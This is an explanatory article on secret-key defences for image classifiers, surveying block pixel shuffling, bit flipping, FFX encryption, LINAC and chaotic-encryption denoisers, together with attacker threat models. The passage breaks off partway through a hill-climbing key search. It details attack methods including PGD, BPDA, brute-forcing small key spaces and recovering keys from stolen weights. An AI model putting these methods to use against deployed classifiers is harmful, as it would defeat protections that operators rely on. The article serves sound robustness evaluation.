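# Testing a keyed machine-learning defence against an attacker who lacks only the key

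## What a keyed defence is and what it promises

A keyed defence protects a machine-learning model with a secret value, the key, and leaves everything else about the protection public. Usually, the defender scrambles every input in a way that depends on the key and trains the model only on scrambled inputs. An attacker who wants to fool the model may read the paper, download the code and collect the same training data, but does not have the key. Researchers brought this idea to image classifiers in 2018 and still propose new versions. The detector in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), for instance, has a public architecture and a secret vector of bits, and its evaluation assumes an attacker who knows all of the architecture but not the bits.

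Keyed defences are appealing because open defences have done so badly. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) estimates that there are about 9,000 papers on attacking and defending image classifiers, and reports that nobody found a satisfactory long-term defence.

### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. In *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense*, AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) show a photograph of a cat that a network labelled "tabby" with 48% confidence. After they added a little noise, the network labelled it "mosquito net" with 99.99% confidence.

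Evaluators define "slightly" with a perturbation budget, the largest change they allow. Two budgets recur in work on keyed defences. With a budget of 8/255 in the L-infinity norm, the attacker may change every pixel value by up to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. With a budget of 0.5 in the L2 norm, the attacker may distribute the change freely across the image, but its total length (the square root of the sum of squares, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1) must not exceed 0.5. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, the L-infinity budget allows a much larger total change. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 gives a length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit. The same defence will therefore tend to look better under the L2 budget, so results from different papers are hard to compare without checking which budgets they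 used.

Most attacks find the harmful change by following a gradient. A classifier's loss, written L(θ, x, y), is a number that grows as the model with weights θ does worse at giving image x its true label y. Training adjusts θ to bring the loss down. The attacker leaves θ alone and adjusts the pixels to push the loss up. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack of this type, repeats one update:

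$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient ∇ₓL measures how the loss would change if each pixel value increased slightly. The sign function keeps only the direction of that change. The step size is α, and Π pulls the result back inside S, the set of changes that the budget allows. AprilPyone and Kiya ran 50 such steps of 2/255 each. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step the size of the whole budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and repeatedly reached similar loss values, which is why they think an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better.

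To compute that gradient, an attacker has to run the whole calculation from pixels to loss. A keyed defence adds a first step that the attacker cannot run without the key.

An attacker may not need access to the target model to make adversarial examples for it. An example made on one model often fools another, which researchers call transfer, so he can train a substitute model, run PGD on it and submit the results to the target. Mądry and colleagues describe such an attacker as having the rough architecture and the training set, and a keyed defence reveals both. Transfer is usually weaker than a direct attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 46% of images correctly under direct attack and more than 64% under transfer.

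### Two measures of an attack

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share that it classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. Subtracting one from 100% doesn't always give the other, because the two aren't always computed over the same images. AprilPyone and Kiya define the success rate over all N test images, but for their main results they compute it on 1,000 images that their models had classified correctly before the attack. If a model classifies half its test images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify all of those, the success rate is 50% over all the images and 100% over the ones the model had right.

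A model can also have a low attack success rate and still be a poor classifier. PGD had a success rate of only 3.42% against one of AprilPyone and Kiya's models, but the model's clean accuracy (its accuracy on unattacked images) was 76.22%, compared with 95.45% for an undefended network of the same design. The defended model's robust accuracy comes to roughly 74%.

Keyed defences made their boldest promise about clean accuracy. Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* that a defender can try to make the model itself insensitive to small changes, or can leave the weak spots in place and make them computationally hard to find. Adversarial training takes the first approach by training the model on adversarial examples so that it resists them, but this lowers clean accuracy. AprilPyone and Kiya measured the accuracy of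 a fast version at 83.80% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 46.44% under PGD. A keyed defence leaves the weak spots in place and relies on attackers being unable to find them without the key.

Similar earlier defences, which had no key, filtered or distorted each image before classification in ways that blocked the gradient. Attackers defeated them with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the real filter on the forward pass but replaces it with a smooth function, often the identity, when computing the gradient. AprilPyone and Kiya explain that such attacks succeed because a filtered image still resembles the original, which makes the identity a decent approximation. BPDA also requires the attacker to be able to run the filter. A secret scrambling step was meant to remove the resemblance and prevent the attacker from running the transformation.

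### Kerckhoffs's principle and the first keyed classifier

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a professor of German in Paris, published six rules for military ciphers. The one people still quote is that a cipher must remain secure even if the enemy obtains its design, so only the key has to stay secret. The reason is that designs leak through captured equipment or bribed staff and are slow to replace, whereas a key is small and its owner can change it.

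Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, applied this to classifiers. They argued that existing defences gave the defender no "information advantage", because the attacker knew as much as the defender or could easily learn the rest, and so could get around the defence. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes the same problem as a game in which the defender moves first and the attacker replies. The designer of a cipher accepts moving first because the key stays secret, whereas the designer of an ordinary classifier defence has kept nothing secret.

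Taran and colleagues therefore put a keyed transform P in front of the network:

$$D(x) = \arg\max_{1 \le j \le M} E\left(P(x, k)\right)_j$$

Here x is the image, k the key and E the network, which returns a score for each of M classes. D picks the class with the highest score. They said P should not depend on the data, or an attacker could learn it from the training set. The key should carry at least as much entropy (roughly, as many unpredictable bits) as the image, so that guessing it is infeasible. Preferably, P should also have no usable gradient. The attacker may see the final answers but must never see P's output, because they conceded that he could use it to work out the key or train a smooth replacement for P. He is a gray-box adversary, one who knows the design and the training data but not the key, though authors disagree on whether he also has the network's weights.

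One part of Kerckhoffs's reasoning applies poorly to keyed classifiers, because their keys are harder to replace. The user of a cipher who suspects a leak can pick a new key, but AprilPyone and Kiya note that replacing a classifier's key means retraining the model, since the weights fit only one key. Taran and colleagues wanted a separate key for each classifier, for example one for every self-driving car, and admitted that this would make training more complex. They gave less thought to a second difficulty, which is that weights that fit only one key must hold some information about it. AprilPyone and Kiya asserted that nobody could extract the key from the model, a claim that attackers who held the weights later tested.

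In their experiments, Taran and colleagues used the simplest P available, a secret random permutation of an image's 784 pixels. They tested it on the first 1,000 test images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). The attacks were FGSM and three versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest distortion that changes the model's answer. The figures are classification errors in per cent, given as ranges where they used two architectures.

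| Attack | MNIST, no defence | MNIST, permuted | Fashion-MNIST, no defence | Fashion-MNIST, permuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.4–3.0 | 7.5–8.6 | 11.2–11.5 |
| FGSM | 92.10 | 18.00 | 60.60 | 27.50 |
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | 100.00 | 8.64 | 100.00 | 12.12 |
| Carlini–Wagner, L0 | 100.00 | 14.53 | 100.00 | 13.48 |
| Carlini–Wagner, L-infinity | 99.99 | 12.24 | 99.90 | 12.55 |

On MNIST, errors under attack fell from 92–100% to 9–18%, and the permutation raised the error on clean images by at most two percentage points. This first result was striking, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because Taran and colleagues describe making the adversarial examples with standard networks and report no run in which the attacker trained his own network behind a permutation of his own. They seem to have measured transfer from an unkeyed model to a keyed one.

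The table also shows, oddly, that FGSM did the least damage to the undefended networks and the most to the permuted ones, on both datasets. A likely reason is that the Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that fools the model it is attacking, so its examples barely cross that model's decision boundary and have no margin for a different model. FGSM is cruder and always changes the input by the full amount allowed. Minimum-distortion attacks are therefore a weak test of a keyed defence.

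### Shuffling within blocks

Permuting the whole image worked for digits but not for photographs. AprilPyone and Kiya found that a network given images permuted this way reached 65.16% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 9.99% on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million larger photographs. PGD at 8/255 lowered the CIFAR-10 accuracy only to 62.63%, but few people would deploy a classifier with such low accuracy on ordinary images.

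Their remedy was to scramble the image locally. The defender cuts it into square blocks of M × M pixels, applies the same keyed transform to the values in every block, and puts the blocks back in place. A 4 × 4 block of a colour image has 48 values, 16 for each colour channel. AprilPyone and Kiya proposed three transforms. In block pixel shuffling, the key seeds a random permutation of the positions in a block. In bit flipping, the key selects half the positions, and each value p at a selected position becomes 255 − p, which flips all eight of its bits. FFX encryption also selects half the positions, but replaces the values there using format-preserving encryption, a cipher whose output has the same format as its input. Under a password, it turns an integer between 0 and 255 into one between 0 and 999, and a final division scales all values back to the range from 0 to 1.

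A 2×2 greyscale block illustrates the first two. Its top row is 10, 200 and its bottom row is 60, 130, so reading row by row gives (10, 200, 60, 130). Suppose the key produces the permutation v = (3, 1, 4, 2), meaning that the first place takes the old third value, the second place takes the old first, and so on. The shuffled block then has 60, 10 on top and 130, 200 below. For bit flipping, suppose the key produces r = (0, 1, 1, 0), which selects the second and third positions. In the original block, 200 then becomes 55 and 60 becomes 195, giving 10, 55 on top and 195, 130 below. The neighbouring block goes through the same v or r.

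(The direction of the permutation is a small trap for anyone reimplementing this. The example follows the formula in Kiya, MaungMaung and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key*, where v gives the place each value comes from. The equation in the 2020 paper has v give the place each value goes to. Either is fine with a random key, as long as training and testing agree.)

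If an attacker adds 8 to the second value, 200 becomes 208. Shuffling moves the extra 8 to fourth place, while flipping makes the second value 47 instead of 55, a change of −8. Both operations preserve the size of any perturbation exactly in the L2 and L-infinity norms, so they filter out nothing. They also have usable gradients, so an attacker with the key could run PGD through them. All the protection comes from the attacker not knowing where the changes will land or with which sign. FFX encryption, by contrast, can change the size of a perturbation, because it can map two neighbouring pixel values to numbers far apart.

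Block size decides how much accuracy survives. AprilPyone and Kiya reported these clean accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent, against 95.45 for the undefended network:

| Block size | Block pixel shuffling | Bit flipping | FFX encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 94.45 | 95.32 | 93.67 |
| 4 × 4 | 91.84 | 93.41 | 92.30 |
| 8 × 8 | 85.12 | 91.54 | 91.99 |
| 16 × 16 | 76.22 | 92.68 | 91.38 |

Accuracy in the shuffling column falls steadily towards the 65.16% of the whole-image permutation, which is equivalent to shuffling a single 32 × 32 block. AprilPyone and Kiya attribute this to the loss of spatial information. A convolutional network combines nearby pixels into edges and textures, and those into larger shapes. Shuffling inside 4 × 4 blocks garbles the finest detail in the same way everywhere but leaves the 8 × 8 grid of blocks in order, so an object's outline remains recognisable. Shuffling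 the whole image can separate any neighbouring pixels. Bit flipping and FFX encryption never move a value, which is consistent with their accuracy depending so little on block size. On ImageNet, where a 4 × 4 block covers a far smaller part of the picture, all three transforms came within about 1.5 points of the undefended 73.70%.

With 4 × 4 blocks, AprilPyone and Kiya reported attack success rates under PGD of 3.30% for shuffling, 4.64% for bit flipping and 1.96% for FFX encryption. The FFX model kept 91.48% accuracy at a budget of 8/255, about twice the figure for fast adversarial training. They claimed to be the first to bring robust accuracy close to ordinary accuracy. In those tests, however, the attacker used the public algorithm with his own key. Two years later Rusu and colleagues, who had the weights but not the key, reduced the robust accuracy of block pixel shuffling to 0%.

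A legitimate user needs the right key to get correct answers from the model. Kiya and colleagues tested a shuffling model that scored 92.58% with the correct key, an average of 20.15% over 100 wrong keys, and 27.77% on images with no shuffling. These figures don't measure security, because an attacker only needs a change to the pixels that makes the model give a wrong answer, and he might find one by working on a different model.

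### LINAC

Rusu and colleagues also proposed a keyed defence with a far more complicated transform, Lossy Implicit Network Activation Coding (LINAC). For every image, the defender trains a new small neural network to predict each pixel's colour from its coordinates. This network has five hidden layers of 256 units. On a CIFAR-10 image, it gets only ten passes over the 1,024 pixels, taken 32 at a time in random order, for a total of 320 updates. The defender then discards the predicted colours and records the 256 activations of the middle hidden layer at each pixel position. This gives an "image" of the same height and width with 256 channels instead of three, and the classifier is trained on these encodings. The key is a 64-bit integer that seeds the random number generator, which sets the small network's starting weights and the order of the pixels in training. Both are the same for every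 image, so a given seed always produces the same encoding of a given image. The classifier scored 93.08% on clean images encoded with the right seed and about 30% on average with random seeds. The encoding is designed to lose detail. When Rusu and colleagues trained the small network for 100 passes and used its colour output directly, it reproduced the images precisely and BPDA attacks defeated the defence. The transform takes about as much computation as running the large classifier once, so it roughly doubles the computation needed to classify each image.

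Sixty-four bits is far below the image-sized entropy that Taran and colleagues wanted a key to have. Rusu and colleagues were also more guarded in their claims, writing of "hindering" attacks and declining to call the classifier robust. They released the classifier's code and weights and printed its key in an appendix, so anyone who attacks it without the key can afterwards check the result against the true transform.

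## Stating what the attacker knows, holds and can observe

"Lacks only the key" can describe several different attackers, and a defence that stops one of them may do nothing against another. Rusu and colleagues and Taran and colleagues both said that their attacker knew everything about the method except the key. Rusu and colleagues assumed that the attacker would also have the classifier's weights, so they could give the weights away. Taran and colleagues assumed that he would not have them, and wanted standard protective measures to keep him from getting the system's parameters and internal results.

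### Four kinds of access

With P for the keyed transform and E for the network, as before, an attacker who lacks the key k might still have any of four things:

- the algorithm and the training data, meaning the recipe for P, the architecture of E and the images the defender trained it on;
- the trained weights, meaning the actual numbers inside E;
- the defended model's answers under the correct key, either as a bare class label or as a full set of scores;
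- the internal values, above all the scrambled image P(x, k).

With an ordinary classifier, an attacker who holds the weights can run the model, so he also has its answers and internal values. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) could therefore write in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a white-box evaluation, in which the attacker knows the whole model, also covers black-box attackers, who see at most its answers. This no longer holds when the defence has a key. A thief who has E but not k cannot compute the defended model's answer to any image, while a customer of the service sees correct answers but has no gradient to follow. Neither attacker is stronger in every respect, so the evaluator has to test both.

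Designers of keyed defences assume that the attacker cannot see internal values, because these can reveal the key. In block pixel shuffling with 4 × 4 colour blocks, an attacker who could see the scrambled block could submit an image in which the block's 48 values are all different and read off the whole permutation. The detector in *Provable Adversarial Detection* turns each pixel value into an integer and rounds it to a neighbouring prime, down or up according to that pixel's secret bit, so that 38 becomes either 37 or 41. The rounded image would reveal the bit for every pixel whose value was not already prime. Taran and colleagues thought it reasonable to treat internal values as hidden because the classifier would run on protected servers or special chips, as biometric systems often do.

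### Two traditions that withhold opposite things

Taran and colleagues assumed an attacker who has the architecture and the training and test data, and who can obtain the class label for any input. The attacker does not have the internal values or, judging by their description, the weights. None of their attacks used the labels returned by the defended model, although the threat model allows it.

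AprilPyone and Kiya assume that the attacker has stolen the model. He has the weights and the algorithm, but neither the key nor any "model output with respect to the correct secret key". They ran three black-box attacks, which need only a model's outputs, against shuffling in 4 × 4 blocks, and reported success rates of at most 5% on CIFAR-10 and 6.26% on ImageNet. They describe the attacker in these tests as querying the protected model with his own key, so these low rates do not show how well the defence would resist an attacker who sees outputs produced with the correct key. Rusu and colleagues adopted this threat model. They gave the attacker the weights and training details, and mentioned guessing the key as a way for him to gain access to the model's inferences.

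*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which broke seven defences, says that every threat model should grant the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and query access, and should state what type of output a query returns. A threat model that withholds the answers to queries does not meet that standard. Carlini and colleagues, however, insist that an attack counts as a break only if it respects the defence's stated limits. Defeating block shuffling by querying it under the correct key therefore does not refute AprilPyone and Kiya's claim, but it does show that nobody should rely on that claim where attackers can see the answers.

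None of these three threat models gives the attacker both the weights and the answers, though he could easily have both. Taran and colleagues, like AprilPyone and Kiya, give self-driving cars as an example of where a keyed classifier might run. Someone who buys such a car can show it altered road signs and watch how it reacts to learn at least some of its answers under the correct key. He may also be able to copy the weights out of its memory. With both, he could test a guessed key by running an image through the copied weights under that key and comparing the scores with the car's own. With only the weights, he would have to judge the guess by how well the model classified labelled images, which is a much vaguer signal.

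The combination does appear in *SpanKey* (2026), a scheme for controlling who may use a neural network. Its attacker may hold leaked weights and send a limited number of queries, and *SpanKey* warns that unlimited queries could help the attacker estimate the secret. But this attacker wants to use the model without permission, so the case offers little evidence about adversarial examples. By contrast, the attacker in *SPRINT* (2025), a keyed method for identifying which generator produced an image, knows the scheme and may query the image generators, but may not query the deployed detector or optimise directly against it.

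### Gray-box, white-box and other names

Researchers differ on whether to call an attacker who lacks only the key "white-box" or "gray-box". Carlini and colleagues give a white-box attacker full knowledge of the system but, as in cryptography, allow the defender to keep a small amount of information secret, such as an encryption key. AprilPyone and Kiya cited this exception and called an attacker who lacks only the key white-box. Other researchers reserve that term for an attacker who also has the key, and call one who lacks only the key gray-box.

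| Source | Name for the attacker | Defended model's weights | Answers under the correct key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taran and colleagues | Gray-box | Withheld | Class labels |
| AprilPyone and Kiya | White-box | Given | Withheld |
| Rusu and colleagues | Full knowledge except the private key | Given | Withheld |
| Hu, Nalisnick and Welling (2022), in *Adversarial Defense via Image Denoising with Chaotic Encryption* | Light gray box | Given | Not used |
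| Hu and colleagues | Dark gray box | Withheld | Not used |
| MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023), in *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* | Gray-box | Only those of the public model it started from | Not used |

Hu and colleagues note that Mądry and colleagues would use "black box" for what they themselves call a "dark gray box". Terms also change between papers by the same researchers. In 2020, AprilPyone and Kiya described a white-box attacker. By 2023, AprilPyone (now listed as MaungMaung, with his names in the other order) and Kiya were describing a gray-box attacker who has less than that white-box attacker.

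A paper can also define a well-informed attacker but test only a weak attack. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Key-based Network*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2018) gave each class a secret random string of bits, trained a network to produce the right string, and rejected any image whose output matched no class. Their gray-box attacker knows the original network and the defence algorithm. On MNIST, they reported detection rates between 94% and 99%, but they made all the adversarial examples against the original network, with no attempt to get past the detector. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to an attacker who is unaware of the defence an "absolute bare-minimum". A reader comparing two gray-box figures should check both what the attacker had and how the attack used it.

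### One defence under three kinds of access

Hu and colleagues' defence scrambles the image with the key, passes it through a network that removes adversarial noise, unscrambles the result and gives it to an ordinary classifier. It is a useful case because they kept the same type of key throughout and varied which weights were public.

The scrambling is a Baker map, a permutation that stretches and stacks pieces of the image. For an image N pixels wide, the key is a list of whole numbers that each divide N and together add up to N. For example, the key (1, 1, 2) cuts a 4 × 4 image into vertical strips one, one and two columns wide. The map then divides each strip into boxes of four pixels and stretches every box into a row. If the pixels are numbered 0 to 15 in reading order, the leftmost strip becomes the bottom row, 12, 8, 4, 0, and the next strip becomes the row above, 13, 9, 5, 1. The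 wide strip holds two boxes, which become the second row from the top, 14, 10, 15, 11, and the top row, 6, 2, 7, 3. One round leaves some local structure that the denoising network can use, and further rounds destroy it.

They attacked the defence with four gradients. The attacker could use the classifier alone, add a denoiser trained without scrambling, add one trained under his own key, or draw a new random key at every PGD step. For each attack they reported the lowest of the four accuracies, which is good practice because a real attacker would use whichever gradient worked best. These are the CIFAR-10 results in the dark gray box, where the attacker has none of the defender's weights and must train his own. The perturbation budget is 8/255, and the figures are accuracies in per cent.

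| Defence | Clean images | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.28 | 47.15 | 7.11 |
| Adversarial training | 84.74 | 72.17 | 70.16 |
| Denoiser without scrambling | 93.58 | 81.15 | 62.37 |
| Denoiser with scrambling | 92.43 | 78.96 | 77.87 |

Comparing the last two rows shows that most of the protection comes from the denoiser and the private weights. The keyed scrambling raises accuracy by 15.5 points under PGD but lowers it by about two under FGSM, so the 77.87% alone would lead readers to overestimate the key's contribution. Hu and colleagues also ran a control worth copying, in which the attacker trained his own weights but used the defender's key. Accuracy under attack was much lower than when the keys differed, so the key does contribute something.

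When they published the weights of both networks (the light gray box), PGD with a new random key at each step seriously weakened the defence if it used only one round of scrambling. They had to add a second round, which reduced clean accuracy somewhat. When they published only the classifier's weights and kept the denoiser's private (the medium gray box), that attack stopped working and one round was enough again.

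They reported that even the light version mostly beat adversarial training, but conceded that the comparison was not entirely fair, because the attacker had the whole adversarially trained model. They also left obvious attacks untried. A 32 × 32 image allows only about 47 million keys, few enough for a computer to try them all, but none of the four gradients they used came from a search for the right key. They also did not test an attacker who trains a substitute on the defended model's answers. They suggested that a defender could hinder such an attacker by choosing at random among several denoisers with different keys, but left the idea for future work.

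### What makes a secret a key

A defender could call almost anything a key, including the entire set of weights. Carlini and colleagues set two conditions for a legitimate secret. It must be easy to replace, so that the defender can efficiently generate a new one after a leak. It must also be impossible to extract, so that someone who can query the system learns nothing about it. Randomness drawn afresh for each input qualifies, but a fixed random vector added to the network's output does not, because an attacker can extract it. If the attacker knows that the network should return (0.7, 0.3) for some image and the service returns (1.1, 0.2), subtracting gives the secret, (0.4, −0.1).

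AprilPyone and Kiya cited both conditions and said their key met them. But the condition on extraction concerns an attacker who learns from the system's answers to his queries. Under their threat model he can't see those answers, so their experiments could not check the condition. The weights could also leak information about the key. *Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection* (2020) acknowledges that someone who stole the model could improve a guessed key by watching the model's accuracy or loss, and leaves the question to later work. In AprilPyone and Kiya's tests, a search of this kind succeeded against bit flipping.

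Hu and colleagues considered this leak when they designed their denoiser. It learns only to remove noise, and a separate step undoes the scrambling. They reasoned that if they trained the network to do both, an attacker with its weights might recover the key by feeding it an image with a single bright column and seeing where the pixels came out. Separating the two steps makes extraction harder, but they don't prove that the weights reveal nothing about the key.

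Most keyed classifiers make it hard to replace the key, because the defender has to retrain the model. AprilPyone and Kiya trained their CIFAR-10 models for 200 passes over 50,000 images, so a new key requires ten million image presentations. On ImageNet, they started from existing weights and still needed 15 passes over 1.28 million much larger images. Retraining may be tolerable for one model on one server, after a leak that the defender notices.

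Later work tried to make the key affect less of the model. MaungMaung and colleagues fine-tuned a public network for each key, in some versions with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the existing weights and trains small matrices alongside them. For a 768 × 768 weight matrix, their rank of 16 means training 24,576 numbers instead of 589,824. Their most accurate model on clean images, for which they fine-tuned all the weights, reached 83.40% on ImageNet, about 1.7 points below the undefended network. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) confines the secret to the layers at either end of a pre-trained network. In the defence of Hu and colleagues, a new key requires a new denoiser but no change to the classifier. The detector in *Provable Adversarial Detection* should take even less work to re-key, since its main network never processes the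 rounded images. The defender would have to round the reference images again and refit a small classifier that works on six numbers per image. Easier re-keying also helps an attacker, who can use the same public network and shortcuts to build own-key substitutes.

### Who holds the key

AprilPyone and Kiya describe two ways to handle the key. The provider can store it and apply it to every input, which they suggest for self-driving cars, or users can supply it with each request, which they suggest for online vision services.

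The assumption that the attacker never sees answers under the correct key holds only if users supply the key themselves. If the provider applies it, anyone who can submit an image, including the attacker, gets an answer under the correct key. If users supply it, an outsider gets answers only under wrong keys, but any customer could leak the key. Because the weights fit only one key, all customers of a model must share it, and the provider cannot shut out one customer without retraining the model for the rest. A dishonest customer already has the key and lacks only the weights.

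Devices raise a similar problem. If every car carries the same key, an owner who extracts it can defeat the defence in the whole fleet. Taran and colleagues therefore wanted a different key for each car. MaungMaung and colleagues build on this idea and expect that adversarial examples for one reverse-engineered device will not work on others. But an owner who takes their own car apart gets an own-key substitute that the manufacturer trained with exactly the right data and settings. Separate keys protect the other cars only if adversarial examples transfer badly between keys. Evaluators should therefore give the attacker one device and its key, then measure the attacker's success on the rest.

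The table below lists what each kind of access lets the attacker do. In every row, the attacker has the algorithm and either the training data or the means to collect similar data.

| What else the attacker has | Attacks this permits | Who assumes it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Guess a key blindly; make adversarial examples on an unkeyed model or an own-key substitute and rely on transfer | Hu and colleagues (dark gray box); MaungMaung and colleagues; *SPRINT* |
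| Another device, including its key | Attack that device directly and rely on transfer to the target | MaungMaung and colleagues, as a scenario |
| The trained weights | Score guessed keys on labelled images; run PGD through the real weights under wrong keys; fit a replacement for the secret transform (parametric bypass approximation) | AprilPyone and Kiya; Rusu and colleagues; Hu and colleagues (light gray box) |
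| Answers under the correct key | Try out adversarial examples and keep those that work; search for one by repeated queries; train a substitute on the answers | Taran and colleagues |
| The weights and the answers | All attacks open to a holder of either; check a guessed key or a fitted replacement against the real answers | *SpanKey*, for unauthorised use and with limited queries |
| Internal values | Read the key off the scrambled image, or train a replacement on pairs of original and scrambled images | Nobody; Taran and colleagues rule it out |

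## Guessing the key

The most direct attack on a keyed defence is to guess the key, and designers usually respond by counting the possible keys. A small number is enough to reject a defence, but a large one is weak evidence in its favour, because an attacker may be able to tell when guesses are getting closer to the key, and many wrong keys may work nearly as well as the right one.

### Counting the keys

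Let n be the number of values in a block, which for a colour block of M × M pixels is 3M². Block pixel shuffling can put those values in any order, so it has n! keys. Bit flipping selects half of the positions, and the number of ways to do that is

$$\binom{n}{n/2} = \frac{n!}{\left((n/2)!\right)^2}$$

A 4 × 4 block has 48 values, which gives about 1.2 × 10⁶¹ keys for shuffling (203 bits) and about 3.2 × 10¹³ for bit flipping (45 bits). A 2 × 2 block has only 12 values, which gives 12! = 479,001,600 keys for shuffling and 12!/(6!)² = 924 for bit flipping.

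FFX encryption has the same count as bit flipping, although it uses a password as well as a key. AprilPyone and Kiya say that the password does not matter and that an attacker can assume any password. The same two researchers, as MaungMaung and Kiya (2021), explain why in *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key*. An encrypted pixel value gives the network almost no information, so the network relies on the values left unencrypted, and an attacker needs to guess only their positions.

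Of AprilPyone and Kiya's CIFAR-10 models, the one using FFX encryption with 2 × 2 blocks had the highest accuracy under PGD at 8/255, 93.01%, but it has only 924 possible keys. An attacker with the weights could test every key on 128 labelled images. That would take 118,272 classifications, about as many as twelve runs through the CIFAR-10 test set. The right key would be obvious, because the model's accuracy is about 94% with it and averages about 16% with a wrong one. AprilPyone and Kiya ran their key searches only on 4 × 4 blocks, and in the later paper they conceded that 2 × 2 blocks permit brute force.

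The formulas also assume that the defender picks uniformly from all the possible patterns. In practice, a random number generator produces the pattern from a seed. MaungMaung and Kiya used 64-bit seeds, so at most 1.8 × 10¹⁹ of the 10⁶¹ permutations can occur, and the seed they chose was 42. Rusu and colleagues obtained LINAC's key by seeding NumPy's generator with 42 and taking the first 64-bit integer it returned. An attacker who guessed this procedure and tried seeds in order from zero would find the key on the 43rd try. This is harmless in an experiment that others need to reproduce, but a deployed system needs a properly random key, and an evaluator should count the possibilities at whichever step allows the fewest.

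### When wrong keys also work

Bigger blocks allow more keys, but they also make bit flipping a much weaker defence on CIFAR-10. The table combines MaungMaung and Kiya's accuracies, averaged over 1,000 wrong keys, with AprilPyone and Kiya's success rates for PGD attacks run under an arbitrary key. Both are in per cent.

| Block size | Keys | Accuracy, right key | Accuracy, wrong keys | PGD success under a wrong key |
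|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 924 | 95.32 | 18.44 | 9.62 |
| 4 × 4 | 3.2 × 10¹³ | 93.41 | 12.67 | 4.64 |
| 8 × 8 | 3.6 × 10⁵⁶ | 91.54 | 71.35 | 84.34 |
| 16 × 16 | 4.5 × 10²²⁹ | 92.68 | 88.27 | 98.98 |

With 16 × 16 blocks, the model also classified 89.00% of untransformed images correctly. It had evidently learned to recognise objects whichever values were inverted, so an attacker could succeed with a random key. But on ImageNet, where a 16 × 16 block covers a small part of the picture, accuracy with the same transform and wrong keys was 0.97%.

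*SpanKey* describes an extreme case of interchangeable keys. Its keys are combinations of a few secret directions, and any of the infinitely many combinations unlocks the model, so an attacker who knows the directions needs only one guess. On MNIST with eight directions, a single random combination gave 99.2% accuracy, and 300 steps of gradient search raised that to 99.3%.

Some recent designers are more careful with such numbers. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026) describes a defence that secretly reorders a network's channels, and notes that 64 channels allow more than 10⁸⁹ orderings. But it does not claim cryptographic secrecy, and it acknowledges that statistics stored in the network may let an attacker sort the channels into rough groups.

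### Random search

AprilPyone and Kiya tested two kinds of random guessing on 4 × 4 blocks. In the first, the attacker submits one image with one guessed key at a time, for up to 20,000 queries. He stops as soon as the model classifies the image correctly, and uses that key to make adversarial examples. In the second, he has the weights and judges each key by its average accuracy over a batch of images. Neither method found a useful key, and an attacker who had not searched for one succeeded about as often. The success rates with one image were 3.80% for shuffling, 3.50% for bit flipping and 1.70% for FFX encryption, and with a batch they were 4.45%, 3.82% and 1.23%.

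The first search was less thorough than its limit of 20,000 queries suggests. An average wrong key gives the correct label for about one image in five with shuffling and one in eight with bit flipping, so the stopping rule will usually end the search after a few guesses, with a key no better than any other.

Another attack added up the PGD gradients from 30 random keys. Its success rates were 1.70% for shuffling, 1.58% for bit flipping and 5.24% for FFX encryption. The failure on bit flipping is unsurprising, because a pixel's gradient changes sign whenever the guessed key inverts that pixel, so the gradients from different keys tend to cancel.

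Rusu and colleagues ran a larger search against LINAC, measuring the defended classifier's accuracy on 100 test images for each of 100,000 random seeds. The mean accuracy was about 30% and the best seed reached 57%, whereas the right key gives over 93%.

The test measures how common good substitutes for the key are, since 100,000 guesses out of 1.8 × 10¹⁹ had no real chance of hitting the key itself. If more than about 3 in 100,000 seeds had worked well, a search of this size would have found at least one with 95% probability. LINAC therefore does not have the weakness of bit flipping with large blocks.

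The top ten seeds scored between 54% and 57%, but part of their lead is likely to be luck. If every wrong seed had a true accuracy of 30%, scores on 100 images would still have a random spread of about 4.6 points, and the luckiest of 100,000 seeds would score around 50%. The top ten scored higher than that, so some seeds probably are better than average. Rusu and colleagues trained substitutes on these ten. Anyone who wants to use such keys should first score them again on fresh images.

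### Hill climbing

A random search throws away everything it learns from a failed guess. AprilPyone and Kiya's heuristic search keeps some of it. The attacker looks for the pattern that the key produces, meaning the permutation or the list of selected positions, and never needs the seed behind it. The search runs as follows:

1. Generate a pattern from a random key.
2. Measure the model's accuracy on a batch of 128 labelled images transformed with that pattern.
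3. Swap two entries of the pattern and measure again. If accuracy has risen, keep the swap. Otherwise, undo it.
4. Do this for every pair of entries, which makes one round, and run ten rounds.
5. Run PGD through the real weights, using the final pattern in place of the secret one.

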